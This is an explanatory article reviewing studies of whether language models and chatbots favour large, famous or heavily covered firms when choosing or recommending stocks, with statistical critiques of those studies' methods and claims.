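Hillert and Ungeheuer found the opposite over a much longer period, using *New York Times* coverage of American firms from 1924 to 2013, adjusted for firm size. The most covered fifth of firms earned 2.76% a year more than the least covered fifth. Heavily covered firms later grew faster in sales and profits and became better governed. Hillert and Ungeheuer suggest that press scrutiny improves management, that articles act as free advertising, and that investors underestimate both benefits.

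They also distinguished persistently high coverage from sudden increases in coverage. Firms whose coverage rose sharply from one year to the next did 10.68% better in the year of the change than firms whose coverage fell sharply, then 5.04% worse over the following two years. One would expect this rise and reversal from an attention shock. Firms with persistently high coverage had no such reversal.

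The longer record deserves more weight, although its article counts are noisy because they include passing mentions and leave out firms whose names are dictionary words, such as Apple. The theory is also less firm than it looks. In *The Investor Recognition Hypothesis in a Dynamic General Equilibrium*, Shapiro extended Merton's model to many periods and found that a less visible stock need not offer a higher return than a more visible, less volatile one. Nobody has established that well-known stocks consistently earn lower returns, so we can't assume that a language model loses money by preferring them.

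### When recognition is a good guide

The psychologists Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2002 that familiarity can be a sensible basis for judgement. Their recognition heuristic is to assume that, when a person recognises only one of two things, the recognised one ranks higher on whatever is in question. They asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans answered correctly, as did all of the Germans, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. Big cities get mentioned more, so having heard of a city is a clue to its population.

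The validity of recognition measures how well it predicts which of two items ranks higher. Among the pairs where a person recognises only one item, let *R* be the number in which the recognised item ranks higher and *W* the number in which it doesn't. Validity is *R*/(*R* + *W*). At 0.5, recognition is no better than a coin toss.

The validity should be well above 0.5 for company size, but there is no such reason to expect that for future returns. Unlike a city's population, a stock's price can depend on fame, and if investors pay more for a stock because it is famous, it offers a lower return.

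Tests of the recognition heuristic on stocks have had mixed results. Borges, Goldstein, Ortmann and Gigerenzer (1999) asked people in Chicago and Munich which companies they recognised. Portfolios of the widely recognised companies mostly beat the market over six months from December 1996. Prices were rising fast, however, and these portfolios may have done well because they held large firms at a time when large firms were doing well. Boyd (2001) repeated the test with American students in a falling market, and the recognised stocks did worse than the market. Andersson and Rakow (2007) found no reliable advantage for either recognised or unrecognised stocks.

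The heuristic also doesn't work when a person recognises both names. A large language model's training data probably includes something about almost every listed company, so the model would have to rely on how familiar each name is instead.

A famous firm's shares may be a poor investment even when fame is a reliable sign of a sound business. Suppose a famous firm earns $10 a share and its stock costs $300, or 30 times earnings. Over five years its earnings double to $20, but investors become willing to pay only 15 times earnings. The stock still costs $300, so its owners have made nothing apart from dividends. An obscure firm also earns $10 a share, but its stock costs $80. Over the same five years its earnings don't grow, but investors come to pay 10 times earnings instead of 8, so the stock rises to $100, a gain of 25%.

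A model that favours large firms therefore behaves more like an institution than like Barber and Odean's individual investors, who bought after attention shocks and, if anything, leaned towards small firms. The table pairs each human tendency with the model behaviour that would resemble it.

| Tendency | Who shows it | Who does not | Similar behaviour in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying after an attention shock | Individual investors, as Barber and Odean found | Professional managers, in general | Favouring a firm more once the prompt includes striking news about it, good or bad |
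| Preferring large firms | Institutions, as Gompers and Metrick found | Funds that specialise in small firms | Favouring the larger of two firms |
| Preferring familiar firms | Phone customers, as Huberman found, and mutual funds, as Falkenstein found | Investors who spread their money across the whole market | Favouring the better known of two firms of equal size with similar accounts |

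## What does the study linking model confidence to firm size show?

Dimino and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that preference confidence rises with firm size. They asked four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) to choose between pairs of American companies and recorded the probabilities behind each choice. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All four are small by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download them and read their token probabilities.

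The sample was about 150 companies listed in the United States. In the basic test, the model was given two companies and had to reply with only the ticker of the better investment. The prompt contained no accounts, share prices or news, so any preference had to come from what the model had learned in training.

The study paired every company with every other company in both orders, with three repetitions, and software limited the model's replies to the two tickers. Nine further questions specified a criterion for the choice, such as financial fundamentals, risk, growth, dividends or market sentiment.

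### From token probabilities to a score for each firm

A ticker may take up more than one token, so the method first works out the probability of the whole ticker. It adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

*ℓ*(*x*) = Σ log *p*(token | the text before it).

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The two totals then go into the same kind of formula as for the single-token replies A and B:

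*p*(A) = *e*<sup>*ℓ*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*ℓ*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*ℓ*(B)</sup>).

Suppose two firms, Alder Foods and Tarn Valves, have the tickers ALDR and TRNV. With Alder first in the prompt, the model gives "AL" a probability of 0.30 and then "DR" 0.60, so *ℓ* is −1.204 − 0.511 = −1.715 and the whole ticker has a probability of 0.18. Tarn's ticker takes three tokens, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.80, so its *ℓ* is −3.219 and its probability is 0.04. The preference confidence for Alder is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or 82%.

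The formula discards the 78% of probability that the model originally put on other text. It also doesn't adjust for how likely each ticker is as text before any question is asked.

If Tarn comes first instead, the model might assign a probability of 0.12 to Alder's ticker and 0.08 to Tarn's, which gives Alder 60%. Averaged over both orders, Alder's preference confidence against Tarn is 71%.

A firm's score is the average of all its comparisons:

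*Y* = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>*m*</sub>) / *m*.

If Alder averages 71% against Tarn and 55%, 64% and 50% against three other firms, its score is the mean, 60%. With 150 firms, each firm faces 149 opponents on one question, three times in each of two orders, for a total of 894 comparisons. The repetitions add almost no information, because Dimino and colleagues set the models to choose the most likely token every time, so a repeated prompt should give nearly the same result. For a correlation between scores and firm size, the number of firms matters far more than the number of prompts.

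The two probabilities in each comparison add up to one, so the firms' scores must average 50%. One firm's score can rise only if others fall, so the scores can't show whether a model favours shares in general. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, used a different method and found that Qwen3-8B does. They gave models equal amounts of good and bad evidence about each of 427 stocks and asked whether to buy or sell. Qwen3-8B favoured buying so strongly that 29.6% of its decisions changed when the researchers adjusted one of its neurons to balance buying and selling.

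A score near 50% could also mean either that the model had no clear preference in any comparison or that it chose the firm with near certainty in half of them and the other firm with near certainty in the rest. Dimino and colleagues' confidence measure is therefore closer to the model's average preference for a firm than to the certainty of its choices.

### What the order of the names does

Models often favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (*Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, 2025) used a very similar method on 18 large technology and media companies. On the general question, Qwen2.5-7B typically gave a company a probability 51 percentage points higher when the prompt listed it first rather than second. The difference was 73 points for a 1.5B model and typically zero for a 14B model.

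The order of the companies still affected the larger model. It gave the first company an extra 28 points when asked about risk. When told to act as a conservative adviser and asked about growth, it favoured the second company by 49 points.

Averaging over both orders stops the order effect from favouring either firm, but it also pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose a model's real preference for Alder is 73%, which is a gap of 1 between the two firms' log-probabilities, and coming first adds 1.4 to a firm's log-probability. Alder then gets 92% in first place and 40% in second, a difference similar to Qwen2.5-7B's. The average is 66%, so the preference looks weaker than it is, and with a large enough order effect it would almost disappear.

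Researchers disagree about how to interpret order effects in preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) treats them as a sign of indifference. GPT-4o, for example, chose option A whether that was $3,000 or a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in either order. Counting "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the models' other choices easier to predict.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that the order of options can also hide a real preference. They asked three older models to choose between wall colours for a child's room. With randomness turned off, the models nearly always chose by position. When they turned randomness up and asked many times, they found a significant preference in eight of twelve cases. The order of the options had made the models choose colours they otherwise preferred less.

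The firm-size study handles order effects fairly well. It uses the probabilities rather than just the final choices, so a weak preference shows up even when the order decides the answer. Averaging over both orders pulls the scores of large and small firms alike towards 50%, so order effects are unlikely to have created the correlation with size, but they do make the size of any single score hard to interpret.

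The order of the options still affects newer models' answers, but how much depends on the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer among four positions in general-knowledge questions. Accuracy varied by 6.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 7.8 for Qwen3-32B, and by less when the models reasoned step by step first. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, tested preferences, which have no correct answer to guide the model. With reasoning turned off, models chose which of two qualities a future update should improve. Among pairs where a model clearly preferred one option, swapping the order changed its preference 43.8% of the time for Qwen3.8-27B, 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Choosing the better investment from two tickers is more like Yazan's task than a general-knowledge quiz.

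### How strongly scores rise with size

In all four models, larger firms tended to have higher scores. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between score and market capitalisation ranged from 0.45 to 0.50. Dimino and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the firms, so a few very large ones can't dominate the result. Another rank measure, Kendall's tau, can be converted into the share of pairs in which the larger firm has the higher score, which would be 50% by chance.

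| | Market capitalisation, ordinary correlation | Market capitalisation, rank correlation | Larger firm has the higher score | Enterprise value, ordinary correlation | Free cash flow, ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 66% | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.24 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 68% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 71% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

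This is a moderate relationship. Based on the squares of the ordinary correlations, market capitalisation accounts for 20% to 25% of the variation in scores, leaving most of it unexplained.

The evidence is weakest for Qwen3-8B. Its ordinary correlation is 0.481, but its rank correlation is only 0.243, which is not statistically significant after a correction for the correlations that arise by chance when a study tests dozens of characteristics. The difference suggests that a few giant firms received very high confidence scores from Qwen3-8B, while size mattered much less among the rest. The abstract's claim that firm size "consistently" raises confidence holds for three of the models but is too strong for this one.

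Dimino and colleagues also say in the abstract that valuation raises confidence, which could easily mislead readers. A highly valued stock is usually one whose price is high relative to its earnings, but "valuation" here refers to market capitalisation and enterprise value, which is roughly market capitalisation plus debt minus cash. The paper groups both under "valuation ratios", though they are dollar amounts that grow with the firm.

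The same goes for the other leading predictors. The next ones after market capitalisation, enterprise value and free cash flow are the number of shares outstanding and the number available for public trading. A company can double its share count by splitting each share in two, without improving its business. Someone studying fundamentals would therefore have little reason to care about that number, but it tends to be higher for large firms.

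### How many firms were in the correlations?

The published correlations seem to cover fewer than 150 firms. This estimate comes from their 95% intervals, since the interval around a correlation *r* depends only on *r* and the number of firms *n*. The Fisher transformation converts *r* to ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), and on that scale the interval extends 1.96/√(*n* − 3) in each direction. For Qwen3-32B and market capitalisation, the interval runs from 0.278 to 0.594, which implies about 100 firms. The interval for free cash flow implies about 86.

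Missing data could explain why free cash flow has fewer firms than market capitalisation. It explains the drop from 150 to 100 less convincingly, because a listed company's market capitalisation is easy to find.

The main result would hold with either sample size. With 150 firms, the interval for a correlation of 0.45 would be 0.31 to 0.57, which is well above zero, as is the interval for the larger sample. The smaller sample matters more for the weaker correlations and for comparisons between firm characteristics. In Qwen3-32B, confidence has a correlation of 0.51 with free cash flow and 0.45 with market capitalisation, a difference much too small to establish that the model responds more to cash than to size.

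### Is free cash flow a sign of good fundamentals?

Dimino and colleagues also checked whether the models' preferences matched the relevant financial data when a question named a criterion. They report the best match for fundamentals, mainly because free cash flow had a correlation of between 0.50 and 0.57 with the scores on that question. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying its running costs and investing in buildings and equipment.

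But free cash flow in dollars is itself a measure of size. If a company merged with an identical one, its free cash flow and market capitalisation would both double, but each dollar invested in it would earn the same as before. Return on assets (profit divided by everything the firm owns) and gross margin (the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of the goods) would not change. These ratios therefore give a better idea of whether a model favours good businesses or just big ones.

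The table shows the ordinary correlation first and the rank correlation second. A dash means that Dimino and colleagues do not list the measure for that model, presumably because it had no significant correlation.

| | Free cash flow | Return on assets | Gross margin | Earnings growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.17 | – | 0.02 / 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.34 / 0.22 | – | 0.10 / 0.27 |
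| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.52 / 0.46 | – | 0.36 / 0.35 | 0.10 / 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 / 0.39 | – | 0.39 / 0.39 | −0.05 / 0.29 |

The match is clearly weaker for the ratios. Return on assets appears for only two models, and neither of its rank correlations is significant. The match is stronger for gross margin in the Qwen2.5 models. Larger firms don't automatically have higher margins, so these models may have learned something about the quality of the businesses. The result could also reflect a bias toward software companies, which tend to have high margins.

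Earnings growth seems almost unrelated to the models' confidence on ordinary correlations, but its rank correlations are significant in all four models. A few firms with enormous growth rates, because their profits rose from almost nothing, could explain the difference. Dimino and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences match growth least of all. But on rank correlations, growth matches them about as well as return on assets does, and because growth is a percentage, a firm's size does not automatically inflate it.

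Telling the models to judge by fundamentals barely changed how closely their scores followed free cash flow. The correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.57 in Qwen3-32B, rose by less in two other models and fell slightly in Qwen2.5-7B. If the models had switched from judging size to judging the accounts, one would expect a larger change that showed up in the ratios.

Dimino and colleagues have interpreted free cash flow in two ways. In their paper, they treat it as the best evidence that the models' preferences are partly grounded in company data. In their summary for their employer, the AI company Domyn, they group it with market capitalisation and enterprise value as a proxy for size, prominence and visibility, and contrast these with fundamental signals such as profitability. The second interpretation fits the figures better.

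Size may also account for some of the other matches. On the question about technical signals, scores rose with average trading volume (correlations of 0.27 to 0.42), which is usually higher for large companies. On the question about risk, Qwen3-32B gave lower scores to firms with volatile share prices, which are often small. None of the matches that Dimino and colleagues list involves share price relative to earnings, so there is no sign here that the scores reflected whether a stock was expensive.

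### Sector and industry

The models also tended to give higher confidence scores to communication services and technology companies than to energy companies and makers of everyday consumer goods. Among narrower industries, software infrastructure, entertainment, internet content and capital markets scored high, while tobacco, packaged foods and lodging scored low.

Dimino and colleagues measure these differences with eta squared, the share of the variation in scores associated with a firm's group. Eta squared was 0.16 to 0.31 for sectors and 0.52 to 0.67 for industries, so industry appears to be the most important influence on a model's preferences, much more important than size.

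Much of the industry figure is an artifact of the number of industries, because eta squared rises with the number of groups even if the groups are meaningless. If every firm had its own industry, industry would "explain" 100% of the variation. Interpreting the figure fairly therefore requires knowing what eta squared random groups would produce.

The published statistics are enough to work this out. Let *a* be the number of industries minus one, and *b* the number of firms minus the number of industries. Random groups would give an average eta squared of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The *F*-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, fixes the ratio of *b* to *a*:

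*b*/*a* = *F*(1 − *η*²)/*η*².

For Qwen3-32B, *F* is 2.342 and eta squared is 0.625, so *b*/*a* is 2.342 × 0.375/0.625, or 1.405. If the firms were sorted at random into the same number of groups, the expected eta squared would be 1/(1 + 1.405), or about 0.42, which is two-thirds of the reported value.

A standard adjustment subtracts *c*, the value expected by chance, and rescales the remainder so that random groups score zero on average: (*η*² − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

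| | Sector, reported | Sector, adjusted | Industry, reported | Industry by chance | Industry, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Industry still explains more than sector does after the adjustment, and all the industry effects are statistically significant, although Qwen3-8B's is only narrowly so. The models therefore seem to prefer some industries over others, but less strongly than the published figures suggest.

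These preferences may also overlap with size. Several of the largest American companies are in software and internet services, so a model that favoured giant firms would also appear to favour those industries. Similarly, a model that favoured technology companies for their growth would appear to favour large firms. The correlations and the industry comparison each cover one characteristic at a time, so they can't show which preference explains the other.

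### Do scores change with the question?

Each firm's score varied surprisingly little across the questions, even though a company that grows fast and pays no dividend should do well on a question about growth and badly on one about dividends. Dimino and colleagues measured this variation in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Near 50%, a change of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. In Qwen3-32B, the typical variation was 0.193 for technology firms, or about five points, and 0.033 for consumer discretionary firms, or less than one point.

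The study calls this anchoring, meaning that a model has a fixed opinion of a company and repeats it whatever the question. We would expect this if a general impression of the firm, such as its fame, shaped the answers. Anchoring would also be a poor way to judge evidence, since the questions asked about different things.

In the smaller models, some of what looks like anchoring may be an order effect hidden by averaging. *Tracing Positional Bias* found that Qwen2.5-7B's order effect ranged from 23 points on innovation to 83 points on fundamentals. If a model gives nearly all its probability to whichever firm comes first, averaging over the two orders puts every firm close to 50% on every question. Its scores will then be very stable because it has hardly expressed any preference. This fits the finding that the smaller model in each Qwen generation varied less than the larger one.

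A five-point shift also matters more when the firms' scores are close together. It would change the ranking little if scores ranged from 20% to 80%, but could reorder all of it if most scores lay between 45% and 55%.

### Familiarity was never measured

Dimino and colleagues suggest that the models favour large, visible firms because size and visibility are "likely overrepresented in pretraining corpora", the collections of text that models learn from. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they did not test it. They did not count mentions of the firms in training text or news articles about them. Counting mentions in the training text would have been difficult because Alibaba does not publish all the text it used to train Qwen, but they could have used news coverage as a rough substitute.

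Dimino and colleagues did not compare famous and obscure firms of the same size, so either familiarity or judgement about fundamentals could have produced the confidence scores. They call their correlations descriptive, and the data support no stronger claim.

Agreement among the four models is only limited evidence that the correlation holds more widely, because they come from one company, probably learned from much of the same text, and answered questions about the same firms. If the correlation depends on that company's particular training methods or on this sample of firms, all four would show it. The study also required an immediate reply, and models that reason at length before answering might choose differently.

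The study calls the preference for large firms a bias, but it did not compare the scores with the returns investors later earned. Large stocks have beaten small ones in some periods and trailed them in others, so the scores alone don't show whether following the models' choices would have been a mistake.

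## Do chatbots recommend the firms that get the most coverage?

People who want investment advice usually ask a chatbot which stocks to buy rather than asking it to choose between two, so the chatbot has to come up with the names itself. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) made requests like this every day for months and concluded that chatbots recommend stocks mainly based on how much media attention the firms receive.

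The researchers started on 22 August 2025 and tested ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In some prompts they asked for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over the next year, and in others they asked the chatbot to actively manage an existing portfolio. In pre-tests, the wording and tone of the request made no difference to the answers. The researchers recorded every recommendation before anyone knew how the stocks would do, so no chatbot could have picked winners from memory, as a model might when tested on years that its training data covers.

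The chatbots recommended only a few stocks, mostly those of large technology companies. ChatGPT 5.0 chose about 20 and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia, which designs AI chips, compared with the 5% an equal split would have put there. Gemini's portfolios held a median of only 4.5 stocks. Chip companies made up an average of 40.9% of holdings across the portfolios, so the chatbots were not just copying the S&P 500. The trade publication ThinkAdvisor quotes the paper's finding that ChatGPT's portfolio became more concentrated as the chatbot managed it.

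The portfolios were also risky. Their average beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, was 1.6. A portfolio with that beta tends to fall 16% when the market falls 10%. When Carlin and colleagues added a prompt asking for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the chatbots kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

Over six months the portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.75 percentage points, a statistically significant margin. The researchers then compared each stock with firms similar in size, returns over the previous year and ratio of accounting value to market value. The margin shrank to 0.64 points, which could easily be chance, so the chatbots showed no skill at picking the best of similar stocks. Their users also avoided the losses that followed when Robinhood users crowded into a stock, but those losses occurred only at smaller firms, and the returns cover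 less than a year, which is a short record.

Some of the concentration probably came from the request, because a prompt that asks for stocks to beat an index nearly rules out the standard advice to buy an index fund. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, gave GPT-5.2 prompts that ordinary people had written. Following its advice would have moved them towards diversified funds. It also recommended that men and women hold different shares of their portfolios in stocks, and differences in their prompts accounted for two-thirds of that gap.

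### Coverage or size?

The recommended firms had an average of 156,800 news articles, about 9.5 times the average of 16,500 for firms in Compustat, a database of company accounts. But the recommended firms were also about 15 times as large by market capitalisation, so they had nearly 40% less coverage per dollar of market value.

This doesn't mean that the chatbots avoided heavily covered firms, since coverage probably grows more slowly than size. If a firm twice as large typically gets about 1.8 times as many articles, size alone would produce roughly the gap that Carlin and colleagues found. A chatbot that chose stocks only by size could have recommended the same firms.

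The stronger evidence comes from fractional logit regressions, a method for explaining quantities between 0 and 1, such as the share of a portfolio in each stock. Using these regressions, Carlin and colleagues report that a firm's ability to grab attention in corporate news was a major driver of the recommendations. But to isolate the effect of attention, a regression has to compare firms of the same size and with the same past returns. A stock that has doubled in a year gets written about, and it also appeals to anyone who expects the rise to continue. If attention doesn't predict the recommendations in that comparison, the apparent effect of media attention may largely reflect a preference for big firms that have recently done well.

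### Two routes from the news to a recommendation

News coverage can affect a chatbot's recommendations through pretraining, which makes the model more familiar with some firms than others, and through retrieval, in which the software searches for current pages and adds them to the prompt. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, reports that the main chatbots gained web browsing between late 2024 and early 2025. The chatbots that Carlin and colleagues tested may therefore have had current news in their prompts.

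With retrieval, a surge of attention to a firm could affect a chatbot's recommendations within hours. If the firm's shares jump 20% on Monday, a search for "best stocks to buy" on Tuesday may return several articles about the firm.

Text in the prompt can sway a model's investment ratings. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models analysts' reports on firms, sometimes with the analyst's rating removed or replaced by a fake one, and the models tended to follow whatever rating they were shown. In a study that Alpha Architect summarises, supplying local news eliminated a gap in ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese firms. A chatbot that retrieves a dozen enthusiastic articles about Nvidia could likewise rate the firm more favourably.

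A chatbot that can search may still use outdated information. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity, and found that their recommendations often relied on outdated or invented information. Accuracy improved when they gave the models companies' official filings to work from.

The actively managed portfolios changed by about 3% a day for ChatGPT 5.0 and 9% for Claude. A model's pretraining doesn't change overnight, but these changes could reflect either news or the randomness with which chatbots normally generate text. The same request can produce different stocks on two runs a minute apart. The portfolios' tilt towards stocks that had risen over the previous year could also have more than one cause. Nvidia had been rising for years, so older training text could have led a model to it as easily as that morning's headlines.

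### When the arguments for buying and selling are balanced

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Hoyoung Lee and colleagues chose 427 firms that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. To supply the evidence, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write eight arguments about each firm, four for buying the stock and four for selling it. Every argument for buying predicted a 5% rise in the price, and every argument for selling predicted a 5% fall.

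The researchers then gave six other models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each stock and asked them to choose "buy" or "sell". Each model chose ten times per stock, with the arguments in random order, and the researchers ran the whole procedure three times. The score has the same form as Barber and Odean's buy-sell imbalance, so eight buy decisions and two sell decisions give a score of 0.6. The table shows the average scores for four groups of firms, divided by market capitalisation.

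| | Largest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Smallest quarter | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Small | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.16 | 0.25 |

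All six models chose to buy the largest firms more often than the smallest. GPT-4.1 was the only one without a general inclination to buy, but it had the widest gap, choosing to buy about 55% of the time for the largest firms and 42% for the smallest. A model can therefore be balanced on average and still favour large firms. Llama 4 Scout had the narrowest gap, perhaps because it chose to buy more than 90% of the time in every group, which left little room for a difference.

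Even the smallest firms in the study belong to an index of large American companies. Lee and colleagues chose prominent firms so that the models would have some information about them and be less likely to produce made-up information. Their results don't show how the models would treat an obscure company.

Technology was the highest-scoring sector in five of the six models, and the sixth, Llama 4 Scout, scored energy slightly higher. Either financial companies or makers of everyday consumer goods came last in every model. The researchers analysed size and sector separately, as Dimino and colleagues did, so the two effects may overlap here too.

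Lee and colleagues attribute both preferences to popularity, reasoning that prominent firms and sectors probably appear more often in training text, but they didn't count how often each firm appears. Balancing the arguments for and against a firm also can't rule out that the preferences reflect fundamentals, because a model can still draw on anything it learned about the firm in training, including decades of steady profits.

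Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have written more persuasive arguments for buying the firms it knew most about, even though every argument included the same 5% forecast. The other models would then have been responding partly to the quality of the writing.

#### Rising stocks or fallen ones?

Lee and colleagues also set a momentum argument, that a rising stock will keep rising, against a contrarian argument, that a stock that has done badly will recover. Each argument appeared equally often on the buying and selling sides. All six models followed the contrarian argument more often than the momentum one, though the margin was narrow for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

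This seems to conflict with the chatbot portfolios, which leaned towards stocks that had recently risen, but the two studies gave models different tasks. A chatbot that has to come up with stocks may name prominent firms, many of which became prominent because their shares rose. Its portfolio would then resemble a momentum investor's even if the model found contrarian arguments more convincing. Carlin and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that chatbots believe in following trends.

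#### Resistance to contrary evidence

The next test used stocks from the sector or size group that each model most preferred, and gave the model more arguments against that preference than for it. When all the arguments opposed the preference, nearly every decision changed. When some supporting arguments remained, for example two for and three against, decisions changed far less often. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the strongest preferences, changed their decisions especially rarely. This may be reasonable, since an investor with good reasons to like a firm needn't abandon it over one extra argument.

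Another version tested the preference for contrarian arguments with equal numbers of arguments on each side, but the opposing arguments predicted a price move of up to 15% and the supporting ones only 5%. Most models still changed their decision less than 60% of the time. This behavior is harder to defend, because anyone who took the forecasts at face value would have changed the decision every time.

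The researchers also measured how uncertain two of the models were. When the arguments were balanced, DeepSeek-V3 was confident in its decisions and GPT-4.1 was very unsure. As more arguments went against the models' preferences, DeepSeek-V3 became less sure and GPT-4.1 became more sure. DeepSeek-V3's initial confidence can't have come from the balance of evidence in the prompt, which was even. Two models are too few to establish that stronger preferences generally bring greater confidence.

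A model's choice can also conflict with its own forecasts. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, irrelevant cues changed a model's financial recommendations while its probability estimates remained sound. A model may therefore favor famous firms without forecasting that they will earn more.

### Apple, Microsoft and the rest of the list

Yuhan Zhi and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*. They built 16,200 prompts from details such as an investor's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance, then gave each prompt to seven models five times. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount invested for every model. Apple was in the top two for six of them, but Llama 3.1 405B showed no preference for it. Qwen-Plus put almost 32% of its stock investments into Apple, and GPT-4o included Microsoft in about 83% of its stock recommendations.

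The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every stock gets the same amount and approaches 1 if a single stock gets nearly everything. The average for stocks was 0.95, but the index covers only stocks that a model recommended at least once, so a long list of rare suggestions pushes it up.

A high Gini index is weaker evidence of a tilt towards particular firms than the amounts going to Apple and Microsoft. If a model recommends the same ten stocks 1,000 times each and never mentions another, its index is 0. If a second model recommends those ten just as often and another 990 stocks once each, its index is 0.90, although its advice is slightly more varied. A fund that held every stock in proportion to its market value would also have a high index.

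Four changes to the prompts, meant to make the models fairer, lowered the index for amounts invested by an average of only 0.02. But telling the model to treat each group fairly lowered the indices of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash by 0.13 and 0.17.

Zhi and colleagues' data don't support their conclusion that the models favour media exposure over solid fundamentals. They didn't compare the firms' exposure or fundamentals, and Apple and Microsoft are both famous and extremely profitable. Nvidia's later prominence in ChatGPT's portfolios also complicates the idea that models simply recommend the most familiar names, since Apple had not become any less famous. Newer training text, web searches, Nvidia's returns and the request to beat the market could all have contributed to the change.

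### Swapping the name in a news story

*Are LLMs Rational Investors?* reports the result that fits least well with a general preference for large firms. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues put the names of 600 Chinese companies into the same 24 news items and 10 exchanges between companies and investors. The companies came in groups of 200 from the top, middle and bottom of the market by size. The researchers also rewrote sums of money as proportions, because a fine that would ruin a small company might be trivial for a large one.

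Most of the 23 models gave different scores when the company's name was changed, but they did not reliably score larger firms higher. Some models favoured certain industries. ChatGLM2-6B, for example, consistently scored media and defence companies lower. A company's name can therefore influence a model's scores through associations that have little to do with the company's size.

Lee and colleagues may have found a size effect, and Zhou and colleagues none, because their tasks differed. Most of the news items in Zhou's study were clearly good or bad, and a scandal is bad news for a company of any size. Balanced arguments, like those in Lee's study, leave more room for a model's existing preferences. But the exchanges with investors in Zhou's study were usually neutral, and its sample included much smaller firms than Lee's, which should have made a preference for size easier to detect. Zhou's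 result is therefore evidence against the claim that models favour large firms in every financial task.

All four studies used models released before the second half of 2026. The newest, ChatGPT 5.2, appears only in the study by Carlin and colleagues, which didn't balance the evidence or swap the names. It is not known whether the controlled experiments would give the same results with newer models.

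### Will chatbots crowd investors into the same stocks?

In his CFA Institute article, Aghbabali argues that a tilt towards well-covered firms could affect the whole market. If many investors use tools that favour the same large, popular stocks, their portfolios will gradually become more alike without anyone intending it. Zhi and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, in which the extra investment makes a favoured firm more visible, which leads models to recommend it even more.

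Aghbabali cites a 2025 study he wrote with Chung and Huh, which found that investors increasingly traded in the same direction after ChatGPT's release. He considers this evidence that AI is making investors' beliefs more alike. Comparing trading before and after the release can't establish that, because much else changed in the markets around the same time. Investors can also trade in the same direction without buying famous stocks. For example, investors who all used a chatbot to summarise a small firm's terrible results might all sell its shares with good reason.

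He also cites Winder and Hildebrand's *Biased echoes* as evidence that AI advice can make portfolios more concentrated and riskier. That could hurt the investors who follow the advice, but their trades would crowd the market only if enough of them followed similar advice.

Aghbabali recognises that cause and effect are hard to separate. A reader told him that six out of seven models had recommended the same well-known platforms, such as Uber and Upwork, for earning extra money. In his reply on the CFA Institute site, he raised the problem of endogeneity, which arises when the supposed effect also influences the cause, or when something else affects both. Popular platforms may get recommended because they are useful, and their usefulness may also be why they became popular.

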